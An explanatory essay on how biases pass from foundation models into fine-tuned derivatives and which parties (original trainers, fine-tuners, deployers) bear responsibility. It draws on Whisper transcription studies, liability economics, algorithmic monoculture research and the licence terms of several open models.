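# Who is responsible for the biases that fine-tuned AI models inherit from foundation models

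## How a bias passes from one organisation's model into another's product

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, mostly from the web, which its developer or other organisations then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose it because such a model is incomplete on its own and everything built on it depends on its soundness, so models adapted from a flawed base inherit the flaw. A speech recogniser that transcribes one dialect poorly, or a language model that refers to every nurse as a woman, can pass that fault on to products whose makers never saw the original training data. When such a product harms someone, the organisations behind it disagree about which of them is responsible.

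Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns from an enormous general dataset, often by predicting a hidden part of each example from the rest, such as a missing word in a sentence. The organisation that pretrains the model is the original trainer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a purpose. An organisation that fine-tunes a model it did not pretrain is a fine-tuner, and the resulting model is a derivative. A deployer uses a model or a derivative on real people or cases.

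### Ways of adapting a foundation model

The lightest fine-tuning method retrains only the last layer. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weighs them to give an answer. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) writes the foundation model as f(x) = Σ φᵢ(x)wᵢ, where the φᵢ are features and the wᵢ are their weights. The fine-tuned model keeps every φᵢ and learns new weights rᵢ, so the fine-tuner can change how much each feature counts but cannot add one. If pretraining never produced a feature that distinguishes two vowels in a dialect, no choice of rᵢ will enable the fine-tuned model to distinguish them.

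Full fine-tuning retrains all the weights, so the features can change too. But it starts from the pretrained weights and is usually short compared with pretraining. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues therefore predicted that the foundation model's properties would largely determine many of the harms people experience.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) writes the adapted weight matrix as W₀ + αBA, where W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are two thin matrices, and α scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the derivative model initially behaves exactly like the foundation model. *FairLoRA* (2024) states that, for a matrix of d rows and k columns, LoRA reduces the number of trainable values from d × k to r × (d + k), where r, the rank, is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, that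 is 65,536 values instead of about 16.8 million. A model trained with LoRA often learns the new task less well than a fully fine-tuned one, but it also seems to forget less of what it learned in pretraining, which can include stereotypes as well as useful knowledge.

Chatbots usually go through two more kinds of fine-tuning before release. In instruction tuning, a language model trains on example requests paired with good answers to learn to do what a user asks. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Both involve new people, who write the examples or compare the answers. Bommasani and colleagues note that annotators' biases can contribute to harm during adaptation, so a biased fine-tuned model has not necessarily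 inherited its bias.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its weights. A "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", and Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that the student also inherits the teacher's faults. Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI first released in 2022; users still download its large version about 4.6 million times a month. It sometimes transcribes sentences nobody spoke, and on 42 clips of plain room noise, it produced words 61.9% of the time. Developers of student models run Whisper over unlabelled audio, filter out the invented sentences and train on what is left. The remaining data contain almost no examples whose correct transcript is empty, so the student never learns to leave a transcript blank. Zolkepli infers this from how the datasets are made; the paper's benchmark covers OpenAI's own models and two Malay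 derivatives, not the distilled students.

### One chain of organisations

Hopkins and colleagues use an imaginary app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits to show how a base model becomes a product. Organisation A pretrains a language model. Organisation B, the app's developer, fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals, C and D.

They model such a chain as a directed graph, G = (V, E). Each node in V is a component, either a model or a dataset, and has an owner. Each edge in E is an arrow from one component to another built from it. A's model and the two hospital datasets are the parents of B's model. The web text that A trained its model on is an ancestor, connected to the app only through A's model.

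Each party may see only a small part of the chain. B knows its model's immediate sources but perhaps little about where those came from. Suppose some of hospital D's transcripts had already been posted online and included in A's pretraining data. B's model might then be overconfident on similar cases, and B, believing its sources were independent, would have no reason to check. Hopkins and colleagues call such links hidden interactions and expect more of them as chains grow longer.

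B also can't simply trace a fault to its source by following the arrows backwards. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when taken apart, with models, which mix like a blended soup. Full fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, and a weight carries no record of who set it. Formally, an operation h produces each component from its parents, and the contributions are non-modular when two different sets of these operations along the chain would give a final model with the same behaviour. For example, an app may garble the speech of older Black patients because A's data held little such speech, or because A's model handled it well until B fine-tuned the model on recordings from two hospitals with few Black patients. The transcripts could look the same in both cases.

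In *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) express the downstream damage as g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down). Here f is the pretrained model, which comes from the upstream data D_up, the model M and the training algorithm A_up, and g combines it with the fine-tuner's own data D_down and algorithm A_down. They add that fine-tuning may hide the effects of biased pretraining data without removing them.

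Where the base model is public, though, anyone can run the same test before and after fine-tuning, and some of the soup comes apart again. Zolkepli did this with Whisper and a derivative by the developer Mesolitica, which had added audio without speech to its training data. On clips of non-speech sound, OpenAI's base model invented words 80.7% of the time and the derivative 9.3%. But the derivative also wrote nothing at all for 58% of clips in which real speech was repeated, and its character error rate on the typical language among 58 rose from about 8% to 126%. Most of the inherited fault had gone, and the fine-tuner had put a new one in its place. (Hopkins and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that undoing an upstream choice can cost the fine-tuner something elsewhere.)

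### What counts as a bias, and as a harm

Bias here means skewed representation, stereotyped associations or unequal error rates. Representation is skewed when some groups appear too rarely or too often in the data or the outputs. Bommasani and colleagues cite both datasets that leave out African Americans and an early Google language model, BERT, that seems to take an Anglocentric view by default. A stereotyped association ties a group to a trait or a role. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. Error rates are unequal when a system is wrong more often for some people than for others.

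In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately speech recognisers transcribed nurses' home visits in New York. They counted wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Amazon's general service had a median error rate of 33% for White patients and 50% for Black patients. Whisper's error rates were high for both groups, at 72% and 75%, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The transcripts came from only ten patients, five in each group, so the exact size of any gap is unreliable.

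A defect that looks neutral can turn out to be a bias once someone checks whom it affects. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper in 2023, including speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, which disproportionately affected people who pause for longer, as people with aphasia commonly do.

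It also matters whether bias is measured upstream, in the foundation model before anyone adapts it, or downstream, in what the derivative does on its own task. Bias transfer occurs when an upstream bias is still present after fine-tuning. An upstream bias can have little effect in one setting and a serious effect in another. Whisper's trouble with long pauses harms hardly anyone when it captions newsreaders, but it matters a great deal when it transcribes stroke patients, who may pause for longer when they speak.

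Once a bias reaches a product, it can harm a group through how the product portrays them or how well it serves them. Bommasani and colleagues mention harmful portrayals such as search results that sexualise Black women and translation systems that default to male pronouns. Poor service includes a missed diagnosis or a voice assistant that does not work for members of the group. A product can serve everyone well and still portray some people badly, as when a portrait generator gives every customer a sharp picture but demeans some of them. One defect can also cause both kinds of harm. In a segment that Koenecke and colleagues reproduce, a speaker recalls being scared of traffic, and Whisper's transcript adds a remark about men being homeless. The addition repeats a stereotype and leaves the speaker with a false record.

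### Four senses of responsibility

The question "who is responsible?" combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

A party is causally responsible for a bias if it helped cause the bias, even in a minor way. One suggested test is whether what the party did was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. A's thin data and B's failure to correct for them can both meet this test. A party is morally responsible, or blameworthy, only if it could also have acted otherwise and foreseen the result, and fell short of the care it owed to others. Porter and colleagues call a duty to fix the bias role-responsibility. This duty comes with a position, concerns what should be done from now on, and can belong to someone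 who did nothing wrong. A party is legally liable if a court can make it pay or punish it. For negligence, common-law courts require a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers.

A party must normally have caused a harm to be blamed or held liable for it, but causing the harm is not enough on its own for either. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can, however, hold a party vicariously responsible for a harm that it did nothing to cause, typically an employer for an employee's wrongs.

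Suppose the transcription app inserts an invented drug allergy into the notes of a patient who pauses often. A caused this by pretraining a model that fills silence with text. B has the duty to fix it, because its contract with hospital C promises monitoring and correction. A doctor at C signs the note unread. The doctor had a clear warning about this fault and ample time to check, and so is to blame for the error staying in the record. The hospital pays compensation, because the law makes it answer for its staff. Each of the four could truthfully be called responsible, but in a different sense, so a person who names A and a person who names the hospital may not disagree.

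The blame would shift if the doctor had only forty seconds between patients. Porter and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for everyone further back in the chain, and of its legal counterpart, the "liability sink". After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, even though engineering failures were well documented.

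Nabla's medical transcription tool, which is built on OpenAI's Whisper, shows how companies in such a chain describe their own roles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", while more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool. Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its model further on 7,000 hours of annotated medical encounters, partly to suppress invented text. It also said that software checks each fact in a note against the transcript and the patient's context, and that the treating clinician reviews the result. Checking a note against the transcript will not by itself expose a sentence that the model invented when transcribing. And because Nabla, citing privacy, does not store recordings by default, the clinician often has only memory to check against. Porter and colleagues would ask whether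 the clinician can practically carry out this review.

### Training stage and party

Saying that a bias comes from pretraining identifies a stage of training but not the party responsible, because one organisation may run several stages. The organisation that pretrained a model often does the instruction tuning and preference training too, so a complaint that fine-tuning failed to remove a bias may be a complaint against that same organisation. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They found that actors frequently hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

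Two organisations can also contribute to the same stage. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as co-creation, in which the provider supplies the foundation model and the computing power, and the downstream firm supplies the specialised data and expertise. Attributing a derivative model's bias to fine-tuning therefore leaves open whether the provider, the downstream firm or both are responsible.

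*Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking for nurses, separates bias tied to dialect, accent or an ageing voice, which fine-tuning can sometimes reduce, from bias in the original sampling of training data, which must be corrected upstream, beyond the hospital's control. The two are hard to separate, since a model often transcribes a dialect wrongly because its training data included too little of it. Even where they can be separated, the distinction only identifies the stage at which the bias can be corrected.

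One view is that the original trainer is responsible for an inherited bias, because it chose the pretraining data and its choices affect every model derived from its own. Another is that the fine-tuner or the deployer is responsible, because it decides what the model is for and whom to use it on. Others, including the maker of the portrait app Lensa, attribute the bias to society, whose inequalities are reflected in the data. A fourth view is that everyone in the chain shares responsibility, each for what it could know and change.

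## The view that the original trainer is responsible

The first argument for holding the original trainer responsible is that it alone chooses the pretraining data. A hospital that fine-tunes a speech recogniser can add recordings of its own patients, but it had no say in whose voices the original trainer collected. The choice of pretraining data measurably affects performance. CLIP and MetaCLIP, two models that match images with text, perform better on new material than models trained on the public dataset LAION-400M. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way the two models' makers balanced the data, taking at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 visual concepts so that common concepts would not crowd out rare ones. Many concepts still had fewer than 20,000 pairs, and products built on CLIP still fail on rare concepts.

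The original trainer should also know the most about the training data. The makers of GPT-4 and Gemini have not published theirs, so a fine-tuner can't inspect it. Similarly, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that users understand their own use of a system best but may not know about limitations discovered earlier in the supply chain.

A third argument is that the original trainer can correct a bias for many systems at once. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues observed that developers were adapting almost all leading language systems from a few foundation models, such as BERT. They called this homogenisation and warned that it creates single points of failure. But an improvement to the base model can also benefit every system built on it, so one repair by the trainer could replace thousands by fine-tuners. This happens automatically only where products call the trainer's current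 model over the internet. A model fine-tuned from a separate copy of the weights keeps the old bias until its developer rebuilds it on the corrected version.

The original trainer also benefits when its model is widely reused. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that pretraining costs so much that a foundation model has to be used repeatedly to justify the expense. Teichmann (2026) counts benefit, along with control, foreseeability and capability, among the principles for dividing duties under the European Union's AI Act, and argues that those who design and train foundation models should bear upstream duties of transparency and safety.

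### The cheapest cost avoider

The economics of law offers a more general argument. It looks for the rule that minimises the combined cost of precautions and harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, write this as minimising c(x) + d(x), where x is the level of care, c(x) is its cost and d(x) is the expected harm. If either of two parties could prevent an accident alone, it is wasteful for both to do so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the party that can prevent it at lower cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should be liable.

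If bargaining cost nothing, the law would not need to find this party. Fine-tuners could club together and pay the original trainer to fix its data whenever that was the cheapest remedy. In practice they don't know one another, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, set out what follows in five steps. They had accidents and pollution in mind, but the steps carry over to inherited bias:

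1. Efficiency favours rules under which people make informed choices between the benefits of an activity and its harms, and between those harms and the cost of avoiding them.
2. If it is uncertain whether a benefit is worth its cost to society, the cost should fall on the party best placed to compare the two. For a gap in pretraining data, that is probably the original trainer, which knows what it collected and what more would cost.
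3. For accidents and pollution, this suggests charging the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply.
4. If nobody is sure who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily bargain with the cheapest avoider and induce it to act. An original trainer that sells access has a contract with every customer and can write testing requirements into it. A small fine-tuner can seldom persuade a large laboratory to change its pretraining data.
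5. Because bargaining is imperfect, someone must also decide whether the market or a direct order will come closer to the best result. Here the choice is between making trainers pay for harm and ordering them to test their models.

The third step depends on how many derivatives the bias affects. Suppose closing a gap in dialect data would cost the original trainer $2 million, while each fine-tuner could close it in its own product for $20,000. If the gap causes harm in 500 derivatives, repairing them separately costs $10 million and the trainer is the cheapest cost avoider. If it causes harm in only 50, the fine-tuners can repair them all for $1 million. The break-even point is 100 derivatives, assuming both repairs work equally well. The argument is therefore strongest for a fault that matters in most uses, such as poor recognition of a widely spoken dialect.

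In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) applies the same reasoning to American law. Courts have held component makers liable partly because those makers may be in the best position to make the product safe. Sharkey concludes that foundation model developers may be liable for a defective component even if they disclaim responsibility for products built on their models.

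Others apply the principle and assign responsibility to a different party. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm with a compliance team is better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) considers a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer, the deployer, the platform and the user could each have prevented the harm, and reasonable people will disagree about whose precaution was cheapest. Both examples depend heavily on what someone did with an output. A gap in pretraining data exists before any customer uses the model, which makes the original trainer a more plausible candidate.

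A harder problem is that the principle assumes one party's care is enough. Often the trainer must collect more varied speech and the fine-tuner must avoid undoing the benefit with narrow data of its own. The quantity to minimise is then c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y), where y is the second party's care. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that if an injurer always pays in full, a victim who could also have taken care has no reason to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the point to the AI chain, where any party that could reduce the harm but faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares rules aimed only at downstream firms to food rules aimed only at restaurants, which could lead suppliers to relax their own checks. This reasoning counts equally against exempting the original trainer and exempting everyone else.

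### Algorithmic monoculture

Sharing a model can also change the harm it does. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate for any one member using it alone.

Their concern was the quality of the decisions. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues turned to the people on the receiving end, and defined outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. For k systems, their measure is

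H = P(all k systems fail the same person) ÷ [P(system 1 fails) × … × P(system k fails)].

The numerator is the observed rate, and the denominator is the rate expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means the two rates are equal, and a higher value means that the same people tend to experience multiple failures.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, all three reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants, or 10 people. If the employers share one model and its mistakes, all three reject the same 1,000 people, or 10%, and H is 100. Both cases produce 3,000 wrongful rejections and the same error rate for each employer, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. However, the shared errors leave 1,000 people with no chance at any of the three employers, whereas nearly all of the 2,710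 people affected by independent errors still have a chance at another employer.

No employer could discover this from its own records, but a supplier to all three could. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) notes that moving liability upstream also makes it easier for the people affected to sue as a group, because they are more likely to be complaining of the same conduct.

Whether sharing a foundation model has this effect is less clear. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues began by testing shared training data, using credit and census records. Models trained on the same sample of people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although their average error rates were almost identical. The researchers then tested shared foundation models on detecting earrings or a necklace in photographs of celebrities. To their surprise,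 models built on CLIP had less homogeneous failures than models trained from scratch. For both images and text, retraining only the last layer produced more homogeneous failures than full fine-tuning, so the fine-tuner's choice of method also affects how homogeneous the failures are.

Another difficulty is that the census results showed clear homogenisation for individuals, but the measure stayed close to 1 for racial groups. A monoculture can therefore shut particular people out everywhere without shutting out their group. This is a serious harm, but most complaints about foundation models concern group bias.

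*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on one multiple-choice test and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first test, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. On the second test, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

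The researchers then had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When the firms used a mix of models, about 20% got none. If every firm used one model for the same job, the figure would be 75%, because they would all pick the same quarter. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor fits whom any firm would turn down. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms shared one model, because they had more offers to choose from.

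*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of one model on 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that the correlation between their errors averaged 0.68. Ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters under the standard formula N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies trading in a market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

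How alarming these figures are depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on how independent models are assumed to behave, and on which models and questions are included. For instance, if one wrong answer in a test is especially plausible, even unrelated models will agree on it more than a third of the time. The 60% may therefore overstate the effect of shared parts. Agreement between different companies' models also complicates the case against any single trainer, because an applicant whom several companies' models reject gains little if only one of those companies corrects its data.

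### Objections and replies

An original trainer can't foresee every use of its model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that both the developer and the deployer of a system built for one task can know or foresee its possible harms. A general-purpose model, however, changes as others adapt it, and the law usually limits liability to harms that a party could foresee. In reply, Sharkey cites a US Supreme Court case about a manufacturer whose turbines were later fitted with another company's asbestos parts. The Court held that the manufacturer could have a duty to warn, and Sharkey infers that an AI developer may be liable for what others add to its model if it has reason to know that they will add it.

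A trainer may also be able to foresee a defect without knowing what products will use the model. A speech laboratory can know that some speakers pause for a long time, and test how its model handles them before release, even if it never anticipates use in a stroke clinic. This argument applies better to unequal error rates than to stereotyped associations, because the harm from an association depends on the product. A link between women and nursing may have no effect in a spam filter but do considerable harm in a tool that ranks job applicants.

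No single base model could satisfy every definition of fairness, even if its trainer had perfect foresight. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing between three tools that predict whether a defendant is dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them for everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as even as the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

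Some fairness criteria conflict mathematically. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 50 people and is right about 40 of them, or 80%. In the second it flags 32 and is right about 16, or 50%. Unless the tool is perfect, its designer can make flagged defendants equally likely to reoffend in both groups only by making the error rates unequal. A court might prefer one criterion and a hospital offering extra check-ups the other, even when both use the same base model.

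Black et al. (2024) reply that the conflict between accuracy and fairness is often avoidable. Many different models can perform a task equally well, so when one of them harms a group disproportionately, a less discriminatory one almost always exists. They want the law to require companies that develop or deploy predictive models for housing, employment and credit to search for these less discriminatory models. That duty suits a fine-tuner better than an original trainer, because a base model has no single task on which to compare equally accurate models. But an original trainer can measure and publish its model's error rates for each group without choosing between definitions of fairness. Some faults, such as a speech recogniser garbling one dialect, also involve no such choice, because no definition of fairness requires them.

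The last objection is that once a trainer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the trainer can't recall the copies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of a system should be liable for failures in that layer, and that owning the finished system should not make a company responsible for layers it doesn't control. By that rule, the trainer would still be responsible for the pretraining data, which it controlled until release, and the fine-tuner for its own changes. Applying the rule requires separating the biases each party introduced, which is hard after full fine-tuning, though testing the model before and after helps.

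Open release weakens the other arguments for holding the original trainer responsible. The trainer may earn little from free copies, it may have no contract that lets it require tests, and its corrections reach only the people who download them. These arguments are much stronger when a company keeps its model on its own servers, charges for each use and can replace the model for every customer at once.

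## The view that the fine-tuner or deployer is responsible

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer knows who is using the model or for what. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), people have downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. Google could not realistically test every variant on the people it affects, while the maker of a variant has only one to test.

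Most harms also depend on what someone does with the model. Suppose an employer uses a fine-tuned model to score job applications, and a bias inherited from pretraining lowers older applicants' scores by five points. Younger applicants average 50 and older applicants 45, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the employer rejects only scores below 30, 97.7% of younger applicants and 93.3% of older ones pass. If it interviews only people who score above 70, the rates are 2.3% and 0.6%, so a younger applicant is more than three and a half times as likely to get an interview. The original trainer contributed the same five-point bias in both cases, so the difference between them comes from the employer's choice of cut-off.

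*Fairness by Calibration*, a published commitment on reducing discrimination by AI systems, states that fine-tuning "makes the result the fine-tuner's responsibility" because it rewrites the model's behaviour. The fine-tuner picks the base model, the extra data and the purpose, so it knows what the product is for even when the original trainer does not. The commitment also lists thresholds, data, prompts and retrieval sources among the ways an application adds its own bias.

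The fine-tuner and the deployer are also the last parties able to test a product before it affects anyone, and they can detect a bias without tracing it to its source. If a transcription app garbles the speech of older Black patients, a trial on their recordings can reveal the problem, and a hospital can refuse to use the app.

Refusal matters because a fine-tuner can decline to build a product even when it finds a bias it can't remove, and only that product is lost. If the original trainer withheld a model because it was unsuitable for one use, everyone with other uses for it would lose it too.

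### Stability AI on user control

Stability AI, which develops the image generator Stable Diffusion, presented a version of this view to the US House of Representatives in 2023. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, the company compared AI to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and wrote that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage" of generated material. It was defending AI as a tool for artists, in a document largely about creative work and copyright, and by "user" it meant the person who types the prompt. But the argument extends easily to fine-tuners, who can retrain the tool as well as use it.

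The comparison works better for how people use a model than for what it produces. A typewriter adds nothing to what the typist types, but someone who asks an image generator for "a nurse" specifies neither sex nor skin colour, and the model supplies both from what it learned in training. Stability AI takes credit for good defaults in its catalogue entry *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024), which advertises images of people with different skin tones and features "without requiring extensive prompting". If the trainer deserves credit for good defaults, it is hard to see why the user should be entirely to blame for bad ones. The 2023 submission also acknowledges that more representative datasets can help reduce bias, and the person typing a prompt can't supply those.

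### Licences and model cards

A trainer that releases a model publishes a licence setting the terms of use, and usually a model card describing the model, its tests and its limits. Some also publish an acceptable-use policy listing forbidden uses.

The licences of five widely fine-tuned model families all make the user responsible for judging whether it is appropriate to use the model, in almost the same words. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it. Stability AI (2024) uses the same phrase for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and adds "or lawfulness". Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral AI's Mistral Small 4 (*Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026) all use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence from 2004 that has the same clause. Apache 2.0 was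 designed for conventional software, whose source code users can often read. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights, and can't tell from reading them whose voices or faces the training data left out.

The model cards differ more, especially on bias. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is the most open about it. It warns that models of this type "can reflect socio-cultural biases embedded in the training material", and refers to data processing and evaluations meant to reduce the risk. The safety evaluations it lists cover hate speech and harassment but not stereotyped associations or unequal error rates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has two sentences on bias and one test, BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a passage does not answer the question asked. Both gpt-oss models performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini. The other three cards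 do not mention bias: Meta's card for Llama 4 (republished as NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, 2025), Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, which does discuss harmful content, misuse and privacy.

Most of the trainers leave testing particular applications to whoever builds them. Meta describes developers as "in the driver seat" and tells them to do safety testing and tuning for their own application before deploying it. Stability AI, which tested mainly in English, recommends that developers "conduct their own testing". Google DeepMind only encourages continuous monitoring and "the exploration of de-biasing techniques" during fine-tuning and other uses. OpenAI warns that some developers will need extra safeguards, and expects "other stakeholders" to make their own decisions about safety. Mistral AI recommends its model for fine-tuning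 but gives no instructions on testing the result.

### Restrictions that follow the model

The licences also differ in which uses they forbid and what a fine-tuner must pass on to its own customers. Meta's and Stability AI's licences incorporate most of their restrictions from separate documents, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss is two sentences long. Earlier models often came with stricter terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) still applies to Gemma models released before Gemma 4, and the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) covered an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. An Open RAIL ("responsible AI licence") lets people use and redistribute a model freely but keeps restrictions on what they do with it, according to RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

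| Model | Terms on discrimination | What the fine-tuner must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta bans discrimination in employment, credit, housing and essential services | The licence, an attribution notice and the label "Built with Llama"; known dangers, to end users |
| Gemma 4 | Google sets none | The Apache licence and notices |
| Earlier Gemma models | Google bans unlawful uses and those on a separate list | The licence, and the use restrictions as an enforceable term |
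| gpt-oss | OpenAI requires users to obey the law | The Apache licence and notices |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral AI forbids uses that violate other people's rights | The Apache licence and notices |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI bans discrimination based on protected attributes | The licence, an attribution notice and the label "Powered by Stability AI" |
| Earlier Stable Diffusion | The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* bans uses with the intent or effect of discriminating | The licence, and the use restrictions as an enforceable term |

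The ban on discriminatory effects matters because almost nobody inherits a bias on purpose. Suppose a fine-tuner builds an advertising tool on the earlier Stable Diffusion, and the tool puts only white families in housing adverts. The fine-tuner has arguably breached the licence, even if the pattern came from the original training data and the fine-tuner never noticed it. A trainer can thus release a biased model under a licence that forbids the effects of that bias. Meta forbids users to "facilitate" discrimination, but it is unclear whether an unintended disparity counts.

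Meta's disclosure rule has a different weakness. It requires fine-tuners to tell end users about "any known dangers" of their systems but gives them no reason to look for dangers, and a fine-tuner that never tests its product may not know of any.

When Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0 in April 2026, it presented the change as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". A company that fine-tunes Gemma 4 no longer has to pass on any restriction on use. Trainers can write terms that apply to every adaptation of a model. One Mistral AI licence binds all derivatives, whoever provides them, but the restriction is a commercial one that requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to get a separate licence.

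*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the RAIL approach, outlines a stronger licence. It would clearly require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions against their own users and to report suspected violations upstream. It would also let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce the terms themselves, a right that none of the licences in the table expressly gives them.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

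A disclaimer generally binds only those who accept it, and mandatory law can override it. Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models, for example, exclude the company's liability "to you", the user. A job applicant wrongly screened out by a fine-tuned model has not accepted the licence and may still be able to sue the foundation model's developer. Sharkey's argument that component makers can be liable despite their disclaimers concerns claims like this.

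An indemnity goes further, because one party promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against another. Meta requires users of Llama 4 to protect it against "any claim by any third party" that arises from their use or distribution of the model. The clause is in the licence's section on intellectual property, but its wording is not limited to that subject. If the rejected applicant sued Meta over a bias from pretraining, Meta could try to recover its costs from the fine-tuner. Stability AI's indemnity covers only uses that breach its licence, but the licence incorporates a ban on discrimination, so a discrimination claim might well qualify.

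Some AI vendors instead promise to protect paying customers against copyright claims, but a promise limited to copyright doesn't help a customer accused of discrimination. The open licences compared here don't protect the fine-tuner against either kind of claim, so a company whose model inherits a bias from Llama 4 could have to pay for Meta's defence as well as its own.

### Data the fine-tuner never received

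Accepting these terms gives a fine-tuner no new power over the bias. A clinic that fine-tunes Llama 4 Scout assumes the risks of using it, but Meta tells the clinic very little about the roughly 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text and images) in the pretraining data. They come from publicly available data, licensed data and Meta's own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, found no research paper for Llama 4 and no datasheet, a document describing a model's training data. It also found the wording about Stable Diffusion 3.5's training data unclear. Even *Fairness by Calibration*, which assigns responsibility for the result of fine-tuning to the fine-tuner, describes inherited bias as coming from data that the deployer "cannot inspect".

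Moving liability to a party that can't do anything about the bias does little to prevent harm, and it gives the foundation model's trainer less reason to correct the data. A small fine-tuner usually has to accept the standard licence or use another model.

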